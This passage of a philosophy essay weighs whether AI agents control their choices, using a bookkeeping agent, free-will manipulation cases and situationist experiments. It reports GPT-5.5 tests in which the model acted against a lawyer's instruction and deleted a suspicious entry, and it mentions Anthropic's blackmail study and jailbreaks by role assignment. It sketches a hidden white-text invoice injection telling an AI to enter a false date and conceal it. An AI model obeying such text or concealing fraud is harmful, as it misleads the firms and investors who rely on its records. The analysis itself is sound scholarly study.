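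Another of their scenarios is close to the invoice agent's work. The founder of a failed company asked GPT-5.5 to send investors notices of their final payments. The files showed a suspicious $35,000 transfer to the founder and contained a lawyer's instruction not to send any figure she had not approved. GPT-5.5 sent the notices. When the founder said that the entry for the transfer was an outdated planning exercise, it removed the entry. But it refused when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting to suggest that the board had approved the transfer.

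In another run of the same scenario, GPT-5.5 refused to send the notice, and in a third it warned the lawyer and the investors. Lynch and colleagues had a second AI model conduct each test, so the agent did not receive identical text every time, and the differences between runs reflect both chance and variation in the text. Still, GPT-5.5 could recognise the fraud and act on it. The founder's story about a planning exercise, if true, might have made deleting the entry acceptable. An agent that believes such a story may misunderstand its situation and still control what it does.

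### Changes that assign a role

To select their dilemmas, Lee and colleagues had a language model answer each one in five roles: a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. In 218 of 657 dilemmas, about a third, one role consistently favoured an outcome that another consistently opposed, however the researchers framed the question. In those dilemmas, changing the assigned role changed the model's choice, and the new choice was stable.

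An agent that behaves differently when the prompt gives it a new role doesn't necessarily lack control. A lawyer who moves from defence to prosecution ought to argue differently, and an agent told that it is now an auditor has reason to raise doubts that it would have left to others as a bookkeeper. Philosopher roles are different, because new values change how the agent weighs its reasons but not the reasons themselves. A jailbreak that succeeds by assigning a villainous role is a clearer failure of control, because no role can make a harmful request acceptable.

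### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza gave the best-known account of this kind of control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask what the mechanism that produced an act would do if the agent had sufficient reason to act differently. A mechanism is whatever led to the act, such as ordinary deliberation, habit or a drug.

The mechanism must meet two requirements, one stricter than the other. It must be regularly receptive to reasons, which means that it recognises them in a pattern other people can understand. Suppose a clerk accepted a delivery note as grounds for correcting a date but rejected the same note with a signed receipt attached. Other people could not understand what she counted as a reason. Some of the reasons the mechanism recognises must also be moral ones.

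However, the mechanism need only be weakly reactive, meaning that in some possible case it would lead the agent to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza chose this weak requirement because weak-willed people are still responsible. A man who stays for another drink when he knows he should go home recognises the reason to leave, and he would leave if the bar caught fire.

Alfred Mele objected that weak reactivity is too lenient a test of control. He imagined an agoraphobic man who has not left his house for ten years, not even for his daughter's wedding next door, but who would run out if the house were on fire. The man is weakly reactive, yet few people would say that he controls whether he attends the wedding. If Mele is right, an AI agent that refuses to write a false date only when the request mentions prison may have very little control over its responses to other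 requests.

Fischer and Ravizza ask whether the mechanism that actually produced an act responds to reasons, not what else the agent might have done. Suppose a hidden device would have forced Ana to type the false date if she had hesitated, but she never hesitated. She couldn't have avoided typing it, yet she did so through her own deliberation, which might well have responded to a good reason if the device had been absent. Fischer and Ravizza therefore hold her responsible. Such cases are harder for List's account, which requires alternative possibilities.

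McGeer and Pettit (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Responsibility*, ask what we mean when we tell someone who ignored a reason that she could have acted on it. If she is usually able to respond to such reasons, we have grounds to expect that she would act on this one, but that doesn't show that she could have done so when she didn't. They answer that the capacity to respond to reasons depends partly on other people. We respond both to the reasons themselves and to what others will think of us if we ignore them. Telling someone that she could have done better helps keep her capable of it.

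On this view, a firm could learn something by telling its agent that an auditor will ask it to explain each change of date. McGeer and Pettit hold that sensitivity to such an audience is part of how the capacity works in people, though a sceptic might call the change irrelevant because backdating is just as wrong whether or not anyone asks about it. A clerk who has once had to explain herself to an auditor remembers it, whereas the agent needs the reminder in every prompt.

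Keshet argues that language models fail Fischer and Ravizza's account because statistical correlations govern their behaviour, and they neither evaluate reasons nor recognise them as reasons. This would mean that no pattern of answers could count in an agent's favour. But Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns which facts would change the act and which would not, and a system can show that pattern whatever equations describe its workings. Keshet's better point is that recognising something *as* a reason may require understanding it. A test of behaviour can show that a delivery note changes the agent's answer in the right way, but not that the agent understands the note.

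### A test with two questions

To test the invoice agent's control over backdating, the manager could check whether its choice changes when the reasons change and stays the same when they don't. The manager could send a request for a false date in two phrasings, and then send the same two phrasings with a delivery note showing that the December date is correct.

| | The choice stays the same when only the wording changes | The choice varies when only the wording changes |
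|---|---|---|
| The choice changes when the reasons change | Responsive: the best evidence for control | Erratic: partial control, less of it the more the wording matters |
| The choice does not change when the reasons change | Rigid: evidence against control, because the refusal may be a reflex | Suggestible: the strongest evidence against control |

Because sampling is random, each prompt needs many runs. The invented figures below show how often four agents refuse. The effect of reasons is the average refusal rate for the false date minus the average for the genuine correction. The effect of wording is the average gap in refusal rates between the two phrasings.

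| Agent | False date, "Please put" | False date, "Could you" | Genuine correction, "Please put" | Genuine correction, "Could you" | Effect of reasons | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | 97% | 95% | 6% | 8% | 89 points | 2 points |
| Erratic | 97% | 41% | 10% | 4% | 62 points | 31 points |
| Rigid | 98% | 97% | 96% | 97% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Suggestible | 90% | 20% | 86% | 20% | 2 points | 68 points |

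A firm that tested only requests for false dates would prefer the rigid agent. If it tested only one phrasing, it could not tell the erratic agent from the responsive one. Averages can also hide which requests cause the problem. The erratic agent's wording effect of 31 points comes almost entirely from requests for false dates, where a polite question lowers its refusal rate by 56 points. It handles genuine corrections well however the manager phrases them.

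The rigid agent may be refusing a genuine correction because the firm's instructions forbid any change of date, as a clerk might. The firm should therefore lift the rule and test again. If the agent still refuses every change, the refusal looks like a reflex. The agent also has to respond correctly, because one that accepted false dates and refused true ones would be sensitive to the facts but dangerous.

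Estimating how often an agent refuses also takes many runs. If it refuses in 10 of 20 runs, its true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. It takes about 400 runs to narrow that range to five points either side.

No published result described above places a model in one of the four cells. Cheung and colleagues changed the wording and kept the reasons fixed, as did Huang, while Anthropic changed the model's reasons for blackmail. Singh and colleagues came closest. They gave each dilemma an urgent and a reflective wording, each with and without the ranked rules, which gives almost exactly the four combinations needed. But they didn't report results separately for each wording, so we don't know whether the urgency made any difference.

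Urgency is also hard to classify. It gives an agent a reason to decide quickly but may give no reason to prefer one option to another. A famous experiment on people raises the same difficulty.

### Seminary students in a hurry

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), the psychologists Darley and Batson sent forty students from Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a short talk, which for some was about the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students the researchers had told they had a few minutes to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those told they were just on time and 10 per cent of those told they were late.

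The figures are less reliable than their fame suggests. They come from only forty students in three groups, so the 10 per cent probably represents one person. Darley and Batson reported that the topic of the talk made no significant difference, but 53 per cent of those due to discuss the parable helped, compared with 29 per cent of the rest. Anthony Greenwald argued in 1975 that these data supported an effect of the parable more than no effect. Darley and Batson also suggested that some of the late students were torn because the experimenter was depending on them to arrive. If so, the hurry was partly a change that gave students a reason to act differently, and those who walked past were weighing one obligation against another.

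In *Lack of Character* (2002), John Doris drew on such experiments to argue that few people have broad traits such as compassion, because their conduct depends too much on small features of the situation. In a 1972 experiment he cites, 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped a stranger pick up dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. Finding a dime is plainly no reason to help, which makes this a purer example of an irrelevant detail affecting behavior, but later researchers who tried to replicate the result failed.

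The experiments challenge responsibility because, if trivial details decide whether we help, our judgement of the reasons may not. Dana Nelkin argued in *Freedom, Responsibility and the Challenge of Situationism* (2005) that the experiments threaten responsibility only to the extent that they show that people cannot act for good reasons, and she doubted that they show this. David Brink, in *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity* (2013), distinguished having a capacity from using it. A student who hurried past a sick man failed to use a capacity he had, and his haste was not the sort of pressure that takes a capacity away.

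Manuel Vargas conceded more in *Situationism and Moral Responsibility* (2013). He thinks the relevant capacities may be present in some circumstances and weak or absent in others, so a person can be responsible in one setting and less so in another.

### Where the comparison holds

A defender of AI agents can draw a useful principle from the human experiments, that failure in one condition does not show incapacity. The erratic agent refuses a false date 97 per cent of the time when the manager says "Please put". By Brink's reasoning, this is evidence that it had the capacity to refuse when she said "Could you" and failed to use it. Anyone who says that the gap between the two wordings alone removes the agent's control should say the same of the students, but most people think the students could have stopped.

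Vargas's view fits AI agents even better. The invoice agent might respond well to reasons about dates and badly to reasons about expenses, and the firm can only find out by testing each kind of choice. It can then judge the agent's control over each kind separately.

But the evidence about models is more damaging in one way. Each student walked the route only once, so the experiment couldn't show how any one of them would have behaved in the other conditions. Engineers can give a single agent every version of a prompt, so a gap of 56 points between two phrasings is a fact about that agent, whereas a gap between groups of students might partly reflect who was in each group.

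The kind of trivial influence matters too. Being late puts a familiar pressure on people, but the label "(A)" puts none on them. According to Dolan, when Cheung and colleagues gave reworded dilemmas to people and to models, the people's answers stayed fairly stable and the models' answers did not. People are inconsistent too, but the models were more inconsistent on the same material. Those models date from 2024, so the comparison needs repeating with current ones.

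People can also correct themselves. A student who learned why he had walked past might stop next time, and McGeer and Pettit would expect other people's reactions to help him. The nearest equivalent for a model is an instruction. Lee and colleagues found that models gave fewer double "no" answers when a prompt asked them to state a moral principle and then apply it. The models gave more when asked to answer, argue against their answer and answer again, perhaps because they went on to defend their first impulse. The first result shows that the models could respond better, but someone else had to write the instruction, and it also increased the share of double "yes" answers.

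### A different wording or a different mechanism?

Perrier and Bennett accept that people and companies also vary, but stress that an agent built on a language model, unlike them, depends on the text that sets it up. A defender of the agent's control may reply that if the text partly makes the agent, a reworded request brings in a different persona, and so a different mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza test only the mechanism that actually operated, so what happened under the other wording would be irrelevant. On this view, the mechanism that answers "Please put" refuses reliably, whatever a different mechanism does in response to "Could you".

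Fischer and Ravizza's account allows this move because they offer no general rule for deciding when two acts come from the same mechanism. They rely on intuitive judgements, which are fairly clear when distinguishing deliberation from hypnosis but much less clear for two prompts that differ by a few words.

Like the claim that the manager's joke had changed the persona, this is open to the objection that no result could count against it. Even the suggestible agent would pass, because each of its mechanisms would be perfectly consistent.

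The defence also undermines itself. If any change of prompt creates a new mechanism, then adding the delivery note creates one too, and the agent that accepts the genuine correction is not using the mechanism that refused the false date. Nobody could then show that a mechanism responds to reasons, because each would only ever receive one prompt and, with sampling switched off, give one answer. To credit the agent with responding to the delivery note, a defender has to say that the mechanism stays the same when the note is added. She then needs some special reason for saying that it changed when "Please put" became "Could you".

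As with the joke, reading the model's activations before it answers could provide that ground. A jailbreak that assigns a villainous role probably changes them a lot, and a polite paraphrase probably changes them much less. If the choice changes but the reading doesn't, the defence fails.

A large shift would not fully secure the agent's control either. Imagine a bookkeeper who switched between an honest character and a crooked one whenever someone said "could you". Each character might respond to reasons in its own way, yet nobody would say that she controlled whether her accounts were honest, because other people's wording determined which character did the work. The firm relies on the whole system, including whatever selects the persona, so the two questions should apply to that system too. A role that the firm assigns openly, such as auditor, passes more easily, because the firm has a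 reason for assigning it and the change of conduct follows from that reason. When the manager assigns a role to get the false date she wants, it also matters whose purposes the agent's responses serve, in addition to whether it responds to reasons.

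## Is the control the agent's own if others write its prompt and train its character?

Suppose the invoice agent refuses to enter false dates however the manager words her requests, but accepts genuine corrections, because a developer trained it to care about accurate records and the firm told it to keep honest books. The agent chose neither the training nor the instruction, so its refusals may be more the developer's and the firm's choice than its own.

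### Design as hidden manipulation

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, argues that this dependence on others removes a machine's control but not a company's. He grants that the two look alike because both represent the world, have goals, compare options and act on the result. His argument starts from the difference between limiting what someone can do and shaping what they want.

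Suppose a schemer wants Zoe to suffer and will secretly block anything Yann does that would spare her. If Yann robs her because he wants to, he can still be responsible, although he had no harmless option. If the schemer instead alters Yann's beliefs and desires so that he can't conceive of doing anything except harming her, Yann still does what he wants, but Courtenage thinks he is not responsible, because the schemer planted the desire. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control, because the victim doesn't know about it and nobody forces him to act against his wishes.

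The argument about machines then runs as follows:

1. People who act on beliefs and desires that someone else secretly planted in them lack the control that responsibility requires.
2. People build a machine to achieve some goal, and they can rely on it only if its design settles which options it considers and how it chooses between them.
3. The machine is as unaware of its design as the victim is of the manipulation.
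4. Therefore the design excuses the machine, permanently, just as manipulation excuses the victim.

Courtenage argues that neither randomness nor the ability to rewrite its own code would free a machine. A person who rolls a die to make a decision has chosen to use the die, whereas a machine's designers put the randomness into it, and the randomness picks only among options that the design allows. A machine that rewrote its own code would judge each change by the standards its designers gave it. But people also revise their values in light of values they already have, so this second argument may imply that people aren't free either.

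Courtenage concedes that a robot's design might be weak enough for the robot to be responsible for what it does. His example is a robot that engineers build to make people happy by being happy itself. They give it only a general definition of happiness and leave it to learn the rest from the people it meets. Teachers shape us too, and we still count as free. Courtenage thinks a threshold between strong and weak design is conceivable, but he doesn't say where it lies or how to define it.

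The concession matters because language models fit his description of a machine less well than the face-recognition software he uses as an example. Post-training encourages fairly general values, and probably no developer ever decided what the invoice agent should say about this invoice. Developers also get traits they never wanted. For example, training GPT-4o on insecure code made it malicious in unrelated contexts. So designing a model doesn't give developers the assurance that step 2 describes. But the agent doesn't gain control just because its designer loses it, since an unwanted side effect of training may be no more the agent's own than an intended trait.

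### Plum, Ernie and the free-will debate

Courtenage takes it for granted that hidden manipulation excuses its victim, but philosophers of free will disagree about this. They usually discuss manipulation in order to test compatibilism. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, defends the best-known argument, which tells four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons:

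- **The button.** Just before Plum considers what to do, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee that he will decide to kill.
- **The program.** They program him long in advance, and he lives a seemingly normal life until the murder.
- **The upbringing.** His community indoctrinates him from childhood to reason selfishly.
- **The ordinary case.** He grows up normally in a world where earlier events determine everything.

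In every version Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists usually set. He endorses his desire to kill, the killing fits his character, and he would have decided differently if his reasons had been different. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He finds no relevant difference between each version and the next, and concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either. He argues that the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision every time.

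In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, nobody interferes with the agent's adult life. A goddess, Diana, knows the laws of nature and the complete state of a deterministic universe. She creates a zygote in a woman, Mary, knowing that it will grow into Ernie, who will perform a particular act thirty years later. If Ernie isn't responsible for the act, it is hard to say why anyone else in that universe would be responsible for theirs.

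These arguments support Courtenage only up to a point. They are meant to show that being designed by someone else is no worse than having an ordinary history in a deterministic world. If they succeed, the invoice agent lacks control, but the manager, the auditor and Courtenage's company directors might lack it too.

### Is the manipulated agent responsible after all?

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, by De Marco and Cyr, divides the replies into two main groups. Hard-line replies accept that the manipulated person is responsible, while soft-line replies excuse him but deny that he is like an ordinary person.

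Harry Frankfurt held that if a manipulator gives someone a new character, that person is responsible for the choices the character leads to, because circumstances we don't control shape all of us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* entry compares responsibility on his view to weight, which depends only on how an object is now. On rival views, responsibility is more like sunburn, since a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it.

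Michael McKenna defends the hard line by starting with the last of the four cases, the ordinary one. An open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible there, and so should be undecided. If the cases don't differ in any relevant way, she should also be undecided about whether he is responsible in the button case. De Marco and Cyr report another suggestion, that we are so ready to blame the manipulator that we wrongly excuse the victim.

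Philosophers who give soft-line replies have to explain what is special about manipulation. Some point to the manipulator, who uses the victim to carry out a plan. Others say that manipulation bypasses the victim's own capacities for shaping her mind. Mele's example of Sweet Sally fits both accounts. She is one of the kindest people on earth until psychologists replace her values with a killer's overnight, and the next day she murders a neighbour.

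The bypassing explanation has trouble with Ernie, who had no capacities for Diana to bypass when she made him. If a freak electromagnetic storm had changed Sally's values, she would seem just as innocent, which is a problem for the explanation that depends on a manipulator. De Marco, writing alone, argues that cases like the storm give supporters of the bypassing view no reason to focus on the manipulator instead.

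In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) examines four readings of Mele's argument and concludes that it is no threat to compatibilism. He extends his criticism to manipulation arguments in general, and De Marco and Cyr summarise the criticism as a dilemma. Either the manipulation itself removes responsibility, in which case ordinary people differ from its victims, or it doesn't, in which case the manipulators are irrelevant to the argument.

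Courtenage faces a similar dilemma. If a machine lacks control because its designers planned what it would do, his argument doesn't cover conduct that nobody planned. If it lacks control because it didn't choose its starting values, no human being has control either. List would reject the second standard. He points out that a judge deciding whether a defendant acted freely doesn't require him to have controlled the whole process that formed his character, since under that requirement nobody could be legally responsible for anything.

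### Making the mechanism one's own

Fischer and Ravizza try to separate harmful histories from ordinary ones by requiring, in addition to reasons-responsiveness, that the mechanism that produces an act be the agent's own. An agent makes the mechanism its own by coming to see itself as an agent and as a fair target of responses such as gratitude and resentment.

Fischer uses this to argue that Plum doesn't own the process that leads to his decision when the neuroscientists intervene directly. If they only design him at the start of his life, he can make the process his own as he grows up, and so he can be responsible for the murder.

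Pereboom replies that Plum owns his reasoning even when the neuroscientists press the button. Bad news or a disgusting smell can briefly make anyone behave worse, and we still consider the person's judgment his own. The button only has to strengthen selfishness that Plum already has. Suppose 15 units of selfishness are just enough to make him kill White, and the neuroscientists produce exactly 15. If he had just heard that a journal had accepted his paper, it would have taken 16, and he would not have killed White. So Plum still responds to his circumstances, even though the neuroscientists know that 15 units guarantee the murder in his actual circumstances.

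Ownership is also hard to establish in an AI agent. The invoice agent can write that it accepts blame for its mistakes, but developers can train a model to write this. Pereboom raises the same problem about people. Manipulators could cause someone to meet the ownership condition, as Fischer and Ravizza acknowledge.

The condition also works badly for companies. Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, observe that many organisations have economic or social incentives never to accept moral responsibility, and that these organisations commit the worst offences. A person who refused to see herself as responsible would lose important relationships, but many organisations wouldn't care about that loss. Under this condition, a company would escape blame because it was shameless, and an AI agent could escape blame because nobody had trained it to express remorse.

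### The developer, the operator and the outsider

The invoice agent's developer shapes its choices by training its character, and the firm, as its operator, does so by writing its standing instructions. An outsider may also shape them by planting an instruction, which engineers call prompt injection. For example, a supplier might send an invoice with white text on a white background that tells any AI reading it to enter 29 December and not to mention the text.

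The table applies the views above to each kind of influence. The first row comes from a view about machines, and the others extend views about people.

| What control depends on | Developer trains the character | Operator writes the instructions | Outsider hides an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design is too weak to count as manipulation | Lost, unless the design is weak | Lost, if the instructions add to a strong design | Already lost under a strong design |
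| The agent now wholeheartedly wants what it does | Kept | Kept | Kept if the text gives it a new character, lost if it only triggers the act |
| Nothing bypassed the agent's own judgment | Kept after the first training, perhaps lost after retraining | Kept if the agent can weigh the instructions | Lost if the agent obeys without weighing the text |
| The act wasn't part of someone else's plan | Lost for planned conduct, kept for side effects | Lost for planned conduct | Lost |
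| The agent owns its way of deciding | Kept if the agent has come to see itself as responsible | Kept on the same condition | Lost if the text replaces its usual way of deciding |

Training resembles the creation of Ernie more than the alteration of Sweet Sally, because the developer didn't erase the values of an already settled agent. An even closer example from the philosophers is Suzie, whom a god creates in an instant as a healthy thirty-year-old with fixed values and false memories of acquiring them. According to Collins and de Haan, McKenna once found it natural to say that she acts freely. The principle he later proposed implies that she doesn't, because she never had a chance to examine those values. The invoice agent hasn't had that chance either, unless its training included one.

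Retraining a finished agent is more like what happened to Sally. If a developer took a model that reliably refused fraud and trained the aversion out of it, a supporter of the bypassing view could say that its new conduct wasn't its own. But this assumes that the model could previously govern its own values, as Sally could, because otherwise the retraining had no such capacity to bypass.

A view that focuses on the manipulator's plan implies that the agent's refusals of false dates would belong to the developer, who intended them. Only conduct that nobody planned could belong to the agent, which is odd because unplanned lapses are the conduct its character explains least. Combined with the evidence on sampling, this view could leave the agent in control of almost nothing.

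An operator's instructions are the least threatening of the three because the agent reads them along with every request, as a clerk reads company policy. "Never change a date without a delivery note" gives it a rule it can apply, and a clerk who follows such a rule keeps control of what she does. Software that rejects all December dates in January only limits the agent's options, and even Courtenage allows that this is compatible with responsibility. "Treat the manager's word as final" comes closer to manipulation because it changes what the agent counts as a reason. But the agent may still be able to judge that a particular order goes too far, as GPT-5.5 did when it refused to rewrite the board minutes.

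Whether hidden text removes control depends on how it works. If the text is a false statement that the goods left on 29 December, it deceives the agent as a forged delivery note would. An agent that believes the statement and enters the date is misinformed, but its control may be intact. If the text works as a command that the agent obeys without considering whether the date is true, the case is much closer to that of the button. The firm could test this by sending the same invoice with a delivery note that contradicts the hidden date. If the agent then refuses to enter that date, it is still weighing evidence.

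If a command of this kind counts as direct manipulation, Buckareff would draw a stronger conclusion. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, he argues that the manipulator's activity becomes part of the process that produces the act, so the process isn't an exercise of the victim's intentional agency. The false date would then be the supplier's act, carried out through the agent. But the manager's open request is also another person's contribution to the outcome, so to apply his argument here we would need to distinguish text that the agent considers from text that simply drives its behavior.

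Hidden text might also say that the agent now works for the supplier and wants what the supplier wants. If the agent takes on this character completely, it is responsible for the false date on Frankfurt's view, but excused on most other views in the table. This is the clearest practical disagreement between them. A firm investigating the false entry would probably agree with the majority, since it would want to know who wrote the text.

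### The founders who wrote the charter

Founders design companies too. They choose a purpose, write a charter and set up procedures, and the company may be unable to change some of these later. Courtenage accepts that this is a form of manipulation, but he thinks a company can still be responsible for what it does because its members have wills of their own that the founders didn't design. The company's values depend partly on theirs, so a board that comes to care about pollution can adopt an environmental policy that the founders never considered. He argues that manipulation excuses an agent only when it is total, and that companies are only partly manipulated.

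He doesn't think an AI agent's users and developers can do the same for it, because they aren't parts of it. A developer may retrain the invoice agent out of concern for honesty, but that doesn't make her free will part of the agent's will.

The claim that only total manipulation excuses is hard to reconcile with the case of Plum, who is only partly manipulated. He is often selfish anyway, he sometimes lets moral reasons guide him, and the neuroscientists push him only once. If partial manipulation can't excuse, Plum is responsible for the murder, and one of the most persuasive examples of manipulation no longer shows that it excuses. If it can, the partial freedom a company leaves its agent may not be enough to make the agent responsible. The claim may also imply that manipulation doesn't excuse language models, since much of what shapes them comes from millions of writers who had no plan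 for them. Courtenage could answer that selecting those writings is part of the design.

A company's members don't always affect its decisions. ACME's founding rules bar it from giving any weight to the environment, so even if its directors love forests, this makes no difference to what it does. In that respect, its design controls it as firmly as a machine's would. Where members' values do determine a company's choices, the company's control starts to look like the members' own. An AI agent has no members to whom its attitudes might really belong, which counts in its favour on List's account of agency and against it on Courtenage's.

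Collins and de Haan think that groups can be responsible for acts that result from features others imposed on them. One of their cases begins when an organisation that has long put workers' safety first goes into involuntary administration through no fault of its own. They would rather revise the requirement that a responsible agent have a suitable history than drop it or deny that groups are responsible in such cases. If they are right, design by others doesn't automatically excuse an agent, and the case against machines needs a further reason.

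One remaining difference is that people in a company can object to its charter and campaign to change it, whereas the invoice agent can object in a reply but usually can't start a revision of its own weights. This gives the company more control over what it will become, but doesn't show that it has more control over a choice it is making now.

### People who start and supervise the agent

Even an agent with concerns of its own may act only when someone gives it a task. Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we shouldn't regard AI systems as acting independently of human beings. He preferred to speak of "human–robot collaborations", in which people initiate, supervise and manage what the machine does. On this view, the manager who sends the request and the staff who watch the agent's work share in its agency.

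List replies that he claims free will for a system only while it is active, so it doesn't matter if the system is idle between prompts. He also thinks initiative comes in degrees, depending on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are. A military drone that watched a coastline for long periods and responded to threats nobody had defined in advance would be taking initiative, even though someone had given it the task.

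This answers the point about starting an agent better than the point about supervising it. A manager also starts Ana's work by handing her an invoice, and Ana still decides whether to type a false date. But if the manager reviews each entry the invoice agent proposes and can reject it, the accounts also depend on the manager's decision. If the agent changes 500 invoices overnight and nobody looks at them until the audit, the manager's supervision hardly affects any one entry. So how far people share in the agent's control depends on how the firm uses the agent.

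Keshet concludes that designers, deployers, users and institutions remain responsible, and that the system does not share that responsibility. Nyholm's idea of collaboration doesn't by itself support excluding the system. When a manager tells a clerk to falsify an invoice and the clerk does it, we usually blame both.
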